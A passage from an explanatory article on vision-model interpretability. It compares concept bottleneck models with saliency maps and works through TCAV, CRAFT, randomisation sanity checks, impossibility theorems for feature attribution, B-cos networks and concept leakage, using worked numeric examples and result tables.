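|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, corrected through pixels | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Table model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Table model, corrected through symbols | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

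The table model learned the confounders even though it used symbols. It lost 17 points on the three classes when the confounders were gone, while the ordinary network lost 29. However, the table model's explanations did show the problem, because they listed "grey" among the properties that counted.

Correcting the ordinary network through pixels moved its saliency maps onto the right objects but raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point with three classes. With seven classes the gain was almost five points, so directing a network to the right objects can help even if some confounders are properties of those objects. Correction through symbols raised accuracy by about ten points with three classes and four with seven.

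The comparison favours the table model in two ways. Its first step was trained on labels for every object's properties, which the ordinary network never received. Its feedback was also more informative, because stating that the class requires a large cube and a large cylinder conveys more than marking a cube and a cylinder. A user who can state the complete rule for every class could apply those rules directly to the table, without a Set Transformer. When Stammer and colleagues gave the Set Transformer the true object properties and corrected it, its test accuracy was nearly perfect.

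A further experiment required less knowledge from the user, whose only feedback was that grey should never matter for any class. Accuracy on unconfounded images of class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. As the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The results also varied a lot between runs. Still, a global rule like this is easy to state in symbols and has no equivalent in pixels, because "grey" has no fixed location in an image.

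### Integrated Gradients over a table

Stammer and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, to explain the Set Transformer. They applied it to the object table, with a table of zeros as the baseline, and kept only the positive values.

Applying a saliency method to concepts instead of pixels distinguishes the grey model from the cube model, which a heat map does not. Let g be 1 if the object is grey and c be 1 if it is a cube. The grey model's score is g, so for a grey cube Integrated Gradients gives "grey" an importance of 1 and "cube" an importance of 0. The cube model's score is c, so its values are reversed. Since Integrated Gradients is a standard post-hoc saliency method, part of the advantage that Stammer and colleagues found comes from the vocabulary of concepts and not from avoiding post-hoc attribution.

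Even attributions to concepts don't fully describe a model, because two models can have the same attributions for one image and score another image differently. For example, a model with the score g × c and one with the score 0.5g + 0.5c both give a grey cube a score of 1. In the product, the gradient for g at step t is t, which averages 0.5 between the baseline and the image, and the same holds for c. In the weighted sum, both gradients are always 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore gives "grey" and "cube" 0.5 each in both models. But for a red cube, the product is 0 and the weighted sum is 0.5.

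Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. A classifier with an explicit formula or rule over its concepts would show whether grey and cube are both required or each contributes half. The experiments on CLEVR-Hans do not test that benefit because the table model has no such formula.

### Testing a network for a concept

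If much of the advantage comes from the vocabulary, defenders of post-hoc explanation can reasonably answer the sixth premise by saying that they can use named concepts too. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which uses named concepts to explain a network that was not trained on them.

1. The user collects example images of a concept, such as "striped", and a set of random images. In one test, 30 examples were enough.
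2. The method records the network's features for all these images at one layer and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction v perpendicular to the boundary, of length 1, represents the concept.
3. For each image of a class, such as "zebra", it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's features and takes the dot product with v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of the images for which this product is positive.

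Suppose a layer has only two features, the gradient of the "zebra" score for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), and the "striped" direction v is (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so moving the features slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the score. If the dot product is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Any set of images produces some direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used networks, they found that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" mattered for zebras, and "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". A heat map highlighting the apron's wearer would not have identified this last association as a gender bias.

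"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" compared TCAV with saliency maps using networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. Some networks had reliable captions and others did not. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the workers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

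The caption and the object were in separate parts of the image, so this should have been an easy case for a method that shows location. But the workers saw no TCAV scores, so the study does not show that people would have understood them better.

TCAV tests only the concepts a user thinks of, so someone who never suspects "grey" will not collect grey examples. The score describes a whole class and does not show where the concept appears in an image. It also counts only whether each product is positive, so a tiny effect on every zebra gives the same score as a large one. The direction may also represent something broader or narrower than its name. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the direction partly represented suits and ties.

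### Combining concepts with locations

Concept Relevance Propagation, a method by Achtibat and colleagues, separates the feature maps that Grad-CAM adds together. It passes shares of the class score backwards through the layers to the pixels. By restricting this flow to one feature at a time, it produces a map for each feature and a number for that feature's contribution. To show what a feature means, it displays the image patches for which that feature contributed most.

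For the northern flicker, this separated the single map into features the researchers called "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and "elongated dots and stripes". The dots on the bird's body contributed the most, although the eye and the stripe had stood out in the ordinary map. The researchers chose the names by interpreting example patches, and they describe that interpretation as subjective.

CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), does not assume that each feature corresponds to one concept. It looks for combinations of features:

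1. It takes images that the network assigned to one class, whether correctly or not, cuts out random crops, and records the network's features for each crop in a table A.
2. It finds two smaller tables, U and W, with no negative entries, such that UWᵀ is as close as possible to A. Each column of W is a concept, expressed as a combination of features. Each row of U gives the strengths of the concepts in one crop.
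3. To measure importance, it multiplies the concept strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features, and runs the rest of the network on them. The importance of a concept is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when only that concept varies.
4. For a new image, it computes the concept strengths and uses a standard saliency method to trace each one back to the pixels.

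If the output were twice the first random number plus the second, the first would contribute four times as much variance as the second, so the two concepts would have importances of 0.8 and 0.2. The importances of concepts that interact can add up to more than 1. If a concept mixes several things, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and repeat the search for concepts in an earlier layer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the method needs features without negative values, which any layer ending in the common ReLU function produces.

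In one example, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map does not explain the mistake. CRAFT finds two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants", and shows where each appears. People who clear snow with a shovel often wear ski pants, and the network seems to have treated the astronaut's trousers as ski pants. According to the sixth premise, a saliency map cannot give this kind of explanation, but CRAFT gives it for an ordinary network with no concept labels.

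Fel and colleagues also tested whether each concept was coherent. They showed people five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked which was the odd one out. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time and other people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Both groups did somewhat better with concepts from the repeated search.

CRAFT does not name the groups of crops it finds, even when they are coherent. Fel and colleagues accept that some of their concepts are hard to label and that people may see what they expect in the examples. There may also be several equally good ways to factor A into U and W, each with different concepts, although the results varied little between runs. By contrast, when a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is trained on human annotations, training penalises a "red crown" score that differs from them. CBMs that name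 their concepts after training lack this advantage over CRAFT.

The network's prediction does not pass through the concepts either. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, CRAFT tests the effect of changing a concept, but it runs that test on the rebuilt features UWᵀ. These only approximate A, and whatever the approximation leaves out can still influence the real label. Computing the label from the concept strengths alone would remove this gap. Rao and colleagues do this with the dictionary entries they find in CLIP, which gives them a concept bottleneck.

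## Whether saliency maps are faithful to the model

CRAFT's explanation can miss something that affected the label. According to the fifth premise, so can every other post-hoc explanation, including an ordinary saliency map.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues, without examining any particular method, that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She treats the explanation as a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what a black box does. People want an explanation because the black box is too complicated to understand, so the second model has to be simpler and therefore cannot equal the black box.

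If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten. Since nobody can tell which cases those are, Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its scores, found that race had a weight in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a formula that includes race could predict the scores well even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

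Rudin points to the near-identical saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for several or all classes can look alike even if the model is always wrong. Readers can't see this similarity when researchers print only the map for the correct class.

But an incomplete account can still be true. An occlusion map leaves out almost everything about the network, but each number in it correctly measures the effect of covering one region. The map also predicts no labels, so it cannot be treated as a second model that disagrees with the first about 10% of them. Rudin comes close to accepting this point and suggests calling many of these methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

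So the argument succeeds against simplified copies of a model, but it doesn't show that saliency maps are unfaithful. The husky and flute maps could both be faithful if the two class scores depend on the same part of the photograph. They would be unfaithful if the method draws the outline of the dog regardless of what the network has learned, and researchers can test for that.

### Scrambling the network

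In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests. Everything a network learns is in its weights, so in the first test they replaced the weights with random numbers and computed the map again. They did this one block at a time, starting from the last layer, until no learned weights were left. They also randomized single layers on their own. If the map stays the same when the weights are randomized, it cannot help anyone debug the network.

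In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map for a CT scan looks the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The team applied the tests to networks trained on ImageNet, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures.

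| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the maps looked much the same |
| Gradient × input | Signs changed, but the maps looked much the same |

Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a layer, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a Grad-CAM map. The maps from both methods did not change however much of the network the team scrambled. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained model.

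Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result because black pixels always score zero with a black baseline. In an image of a white digit on black, only the digit's pixels can have other scores, so the digit appears in the map even if the gradients are random. Randomising the weights does change which of those pixels count for or against the class. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs. They warn that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

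### Does the result depend on the picture?

An image of a single digit on an empty background is an odd test case for saliency maps, because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a network with random weights may still respond to the digit, in which case a correct map for it would look like a correct map for the trained network. The similarity would come from the task, not from a fault in the saliency method. ImageNet photographs have a milder version of this problem, because many show one centred object.

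They therefore built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, half the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify the incomplete ones. In another, some pictures contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. One network learned to classify the added shape and another the digit. A third task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. In the tasks with two objects, its maps highlighted the one that determined the label.

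So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the network, at least sometimes, and is not merely an edge detector. But with an ordinary photograph of one bird, which is the situation Adebayo and colleagues tested, a viewer still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method whose maps never depend on the model is useless. They worry that nearly every method may pass a carefully designed version of the test, which would then give no reason to prefer one method over another.

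The type of network matters too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested four methods on three networks that find and label objects in a scene. For one network, all four methods responded strongly to randomised weights. For another, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation did badly. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the network than on the method, though they judged the maps partly by eye and used only 15 images. Chaszczewicz concludes more generally that failing a check depends on the method, model and task together.

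### Flaws in the test itself

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the regions of the photograph that each map scored highest, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. Confidence should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than gradients or Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the test with randomised weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the class score backwards through the layers, also did much better than those two methods.

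They found two reasons for the mismatch. The first is that noise scores well. A common way to compare the maps before and after scrambling is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is near 1 for images that look alike. One of its factors is

(2 × cov + C) / (var₁ + var₂ + C)

where var₁ and var₂ are the variances of the two maps, cov is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical maps have a covariance of 1, so the factor is 1. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about 0, so it is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. By the logic of the test, noise would be an excellent explanation because it changes completely every time. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which may be part of why they pass.

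The second reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of features is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. A theorem in the paper implies that, when the stronger group's contribution to the next unit is positive, the chance that random weights give the weaker group a larger one is at most about 3%. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in such a network, its class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so an unchanged map was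 correct.

They agree that a map should change when the model's weights change. But when several methods pass that test, they object to ranking them by how much their maps change, since a method could improve its rank by becoming noisier. Their own blurring test is also imperfect, because it feeds the network images unlike those it learned from, and hiding regions in a different way would give different numbers.

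### The randomisation test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test but disagree about how to interpret it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) treats a complete change in the map as the desirable result, an interpretation that Binder and colleagues criticise. In the Distance Explainer study, randomising only the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92 between the old and new maps. This is a poor score by the paper's own standard, but the maps may have changed little because the network was still computing nearly the same thing. Checking this would require comparing the change in the maps with the change in the network's output.

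*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also interprets a larger change as greater dependence on what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is more cautious. Its checklist requires at least one randomisation test, along with one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The paper adds that strong claims about how a particular model reasons should not rest solely on a method that barely responds to the weights.

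If a saliency map fails the test on a given kind of image, that is a good reason not to rely on it for that kind of image. Passing shows that the map depends on the network's weights, but a map can depend on every weight and still mislead someone about what the network would do.

### A theorem about what the scores can tell

People often look at a saliency map to find out what would happen if the image were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot, in general, answer this question. The family consists of the methods with two properties that their designers present as strengths:

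- **Completeness:** the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features.

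The simplest case has one feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A computes f(x) = x. Model B computes 3x when x is at most 0.5 and 2 − x otherwise.

| x | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Both models rise from 0 to 1 overall, but at the input model A is increasing and model B is decreasing. Because the input is a distance of 1 from the baseline, the Integrated Gradients score equals the average slope between them. Model A has a slope of 1 throughout, so its score is 1. Model B has a slope of 3 over the first half and −1 over the second, so its score is also (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Someone who takes the positive score to mean that increasing the feature raises the output would be right about model A but wrong about model B. Any other method that satisfies completeness would give both models the same score, because with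 a single feature completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0) = 1.

Models that are identical near the input can also get different scores. Let model C compute 1 − x for x up to 0.5 and x after that. It matches model A near the input, but its output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so its score is 0. A score of zero therefore does not mean that the model ignores the feature. By linearity, these examples also apply to models with many features, since such a model may depend on only one of them.

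The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline puts some weight on values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Second, the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear, with a few pieces, outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

Suppose a user has a rule that turns a score into an answer, either "the output rises" or "the output falls". Let p be the rule's chance of being right for the rising model it handles worst, and q its chance for the falling model it handles worst. By the theorem, p + q is at most 1. Tossing a coin already reaches this limit with ½ + ½, as does always answering "rises" with 1 + 0, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

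This theorem covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one simple family of curves, the sign of the score disagreed with the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of three standard sets of small images and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing at predicting whether brightening the pixel would raise the output and whether the pixel mattered. Plain gradients did no better on the images, although they often did on tables of data. Few people want to know about the brightness of one pixel, and these experiments are weaker evidence about maps of whole regions, although the theorem also applies to groups of features.

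### What the theorem does not reach

The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. It does not cover plain gradients, which are always right for a small enough change. In the example, they give 1 for model A and −1 for model B. How small the change has to be depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM either, since the values in its map do not add up to a difference in output, but this does not show that Grad-CAM does any better.

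All the common saliency methods recover a linear model exactly. In most concept bottleneck models, the step from concepts to label is linear, so these methods recover it too, though a reader can already see its weights.

People can also test whether a classifier responds to a feature, such as a watermark on an x-ray, by changing the feature many times and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time and never give a false positive. An occlusion map is a crude version of this experiment that tests only the effect of covering one part of the image at a time with a grey square.

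The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are false. Both models' outputs in the example rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, as the Integrated Gradients scores indicate. The objection to Rudin's argument therefore still holds, but the map is a true partial account only of how the input compares with a black image, which hardly anyone looking at a chest x-ray wants to know.

### Finding a flaw nobody suspects

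Saliency maps have a reputation for exposing classifiers that rely on confounders. In a well-known case, an explanation showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether this works for someone who doesn't know what to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the x-rays.

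They built such networks on purpose, using x-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), x-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. To the training images of one class they added a signal, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class. A "normal" network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

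The following figures are SSIM scores for the tag in the hand x-rays. The researchers regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything over 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
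| Normal network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image.)

The second row shows that the maps highlight the tag even when the network ignores it. This undermines the first row's encouraging result for someone who already suspects the tag and picks a tagged x-ray to check. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Maps that highlight a tag the network ignores are unfaithful, and would lead people to reject a sound model.

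The third row represents the unsuspecting engineer, who looks at ordinary x-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. The numbers are less clear, since the two networks' maps were only weakly similar for three of the methods. But Binder's team showed that SSIM is low for noisy maps in any case, and the engineer has only one network and so has no second set of maps to compare. Even a faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the x-ray. With the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

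They also tested TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied these as concepts, missed the blur, and raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for the spurious and normal networks were too similar to tell apart. A concept bottleneck model with no "hospital tag" on its list has the same limitation, because the tag can only appear as an unexplained error in another concept's score.

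Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious signals and left the others to find out for themselves. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
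|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw a saliency map were slightly warier of the network that relied on a spurious signal than people who saw only its predictions, but their average rating of 3 was the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's list of concepts rejected the network.

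### Networks whose heat map is the computation

All the methods so far are applied to a network without changing it. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) changes the network so that an exact heat map comes with the prediction.

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to length 1, and then multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the angle between the weights and the input:

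output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The factor disappears when B = 1, but with a larger B, the unit responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input.

With B = 2, an input of (3, 4) and weights of (0.96, 0.28), the weighted sum is 2.88 + 1.12 = 4. The input has length 5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8 and the output is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Multiplying the input by "effective weights" of 0.8 × (0.96, 0.28) = (0.768, 0.224) gives the same result, so the two input values contribute 2.304 and 0.896. If a unit in the next layer has an effective weight of 0.5 for this one, it receives 1.6, of which 1.152 and 0.448 come from the two input values.

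Repeating this through all the layers turns the whole network into one linear formula, W(x) · x, whose weights W(x) depend on the image x. The heat map shows each pixel's term in this sum, and the terms add up exactly to the class score. Rudin's argument allows for this exception because the explanation is the model's own computation rather than a second model's approximation of it.

Exactness alone is not unusual, since most ordinary networks also reduce to a linear formula plus a constant for any single image. But the weights in that formula are usually unreadable, and a map based on them leaves out the constant. When Böhle and his co-authors kept constants in some of their networks, the constants accounted for most of the gap between the two leading classes. B-cos networks omit these constants. The angle factor makes the weights readable, because a unit can give its largest output only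 if its weights line up with the input, and training for high scores on the correct class pushes the weights into line. The networks also receive each colour together with its opposite, so that black pixels can count as evidence.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to most common types of network. With standard training on ImageNet, the convolutional versions lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. The loss reached five points for one newer design with longer training, and ten for the smallest transformer. The paper also tested the maps on grids of nine photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive evidence for a class lay on the right photograph. The B-cos maps scored 90% for one widely used network, while Integrated Gradients scored about 58% on the same B-cos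 network and 27% on the ordinary version. These results are evidence that the maps are specific, but the case for their faithfulness rests on the algebra, because a faithful map should highlight the wrong photograph if the network is using it.

Some of their networks similarly learned to use the edges of the picture to raise the scores of all classes at once, and then subtracted evidence for the wrong ones. The maps accurately highlighted the edges, but they were unhelpful until the team changed the training to discourage networks from using the edges this way. The maps for the transformers are also slightly incomplete, because they leave out the information these networks add about each patch's position.

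An exact map can still mislead a reader about how changing the image would affect the output. In the example above, the second input contributes +0.896, but raising it from 4 to 5 widens the angle between the input vector and the weights, and the output falls from 3.2 to about 3.14. The contributions describe the sum only for this image, because W(x) changes with the image.

Premise 5 is therefore a sound warning about post-hoc maps, some of which highlight things the model doesn't use. It is a weaker reason to prefer concepts, because designers can build networks that provide faithful heat maps. Such maps still don't name the property that the network detected in the highlighted pixels.

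## Whether concept scores mean what their names say

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can give a photograph a score of 0.9 for "curved beak" and use that score to compute the label, even if the score has little to do with the beak. The second premise, that concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, therefore needs testing as much as the faithfulness of a saliency map does.

### Leakage and grounding

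Leakage is information about the label that concept scores or vectors carry beyond what the concept names express. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so these features do not distinguish them. But the concept predictor might give cats 0.95 for "fur" and 0.90 for "tail", and dogs the reverse. All four scores correctly indicate that the feature is present, yet the label predictor can still separate cats from dogs by checking which score is higher.

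Grounding is the link between a concept score and the visual evidence a person would accept for that concept. A "curved beak" score is badly grounded if the network derives it from plumage that identifies a curved-beaked species, even though such a score can be right on almost every photograph.

Leakage and poor grounding can occur separately. A model that rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1 cannot use small differences between its "fur" and "tail" scores to distinguish cats from dogs, but it can still derive "curved beak" from plumage. A score that depends only on the pixels of the beak is well grounded, but it leaks information about the species if it is always 0.95 for one curved-beaked species and 0.90 for another.

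### The first evidence

Koh and colleagues had found that concept scores drift from their annotations when joint training gives the concepts little weight. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage does not require joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct answer was always no, so the true concept values gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network predicted odd or even from the two concept probabilities and was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

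The probabilities helped because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". They vary with the digit's shape even when none of the digits is a 4, and shape is a clue to whether the digit is odd or even.

In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had scores for only two of them. When those two concepts agree, they determine the label, and when they differ, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The best possible AUC from their true values is therefore 0.875. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unnamed unit to the model, hoping it would learn the missing concept. It did not do so consistently, and the named scores still carried information about other concepts.

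In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained CBMs on the knee x-rays with one concept at a time. For one of the ten concepts, the true value alone predicted the arthritis grade with an error of 0.80. The independent and sequential models had similar errors, 0.79 and 0.75. The joint model's error was 0.44, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts, so a score supposedly about one feature of the knee carried nearly all the information the ten-concept model used to predict the grade.

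The same researchers also examined grounding, but their evidence for it is weaker. They computed saliency maps for individual concepts on the bird photographs in CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. But they used plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which can highlight things a network ignores. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. The maps were a good reason to look for better tests, but the single-concept result does not depend on them.

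### Yes-or-no concepts and a side channel

Havasi and colleagues tried to stop leakage by passing only zeros and ones to the label predictor, which they trained on the true concepts. For each image, the model samples 200 lists of concepts from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions. An improved version predicts each concept based partly on the earlier ones, so it can learn, for example, that fur and scales exclude each other.

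The table shows their results on CUB. A photograph counts in the middle column only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, probabilities, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with a small λ predicted the correct species for four in five photographs but got every concept right for only one in a thousand. Correcting its concepts made its species predictions less accurate, whereas corrections improved the yes-or-no models.

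In the last row, the network may be recognising the species and reproducing its list of concepts without checking the wings or beak. It can do this because the majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same concepts. The row's two percentages are almost equal, as we would expect if the network did this, but that doesn't prove it did.

There is better evidence that rounding concept scores removes information carried in their decimals. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the label. Unrounded scores still predicted the label well, but rounded scores did little better than chance. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of random yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image.

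Yes-or-no concepts lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns during training (100 of them on CUB). With it, the model matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model with the same incomplete list, and it still responded to corrections. Users can also switch the side channel off, and the model then fills in its likely values from the named concepts. While the side channel is on, the first premise is false because the label no longer depends on the named concept scores alone.

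### Measuring how much a score leaks

Two models can predict concepts equally well and leak very different amounts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the difference with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, in bits, and the mutual information I(a; y) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once a is known. For a concept with true value c and predicted score ĉ, the concepts-task leakage is

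CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y))

Suppose there are four equally common species, so H(y) is 2 bits, and two of them have a red crown. Knowing the true value of "red crown" halves the possibilities, so it provides 1 bit of information about the species. Suppose also that the model always scores the two red-crowned species 0.9 and 0.8, and the other two 0.2 and 0.1. The score then identifies the species, so it provides 2 bits, and the leakage is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the model's concept accuracy would still be 100%.

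Parisini and colleagues checked the leakage score against the accuracy that models lose to leakage when every concept has its true value. The correlation was 0.72 on CUB and ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 on seven other datasets. For models with yes-or-no concepts, the score was close to zero, as it should be.

They also used it to look for causes of leakage. Leakage rose when the concepts had little weight in training, and in 14 of 15 comparisons it was higher when the concept list was incomplete. It also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the label predictor was linear but the true rule was not. A linear formula is easy to read, as the third premise requires. But if it is too simple for the task, training can push the missing complexity into the concept scores, where it can't be read.

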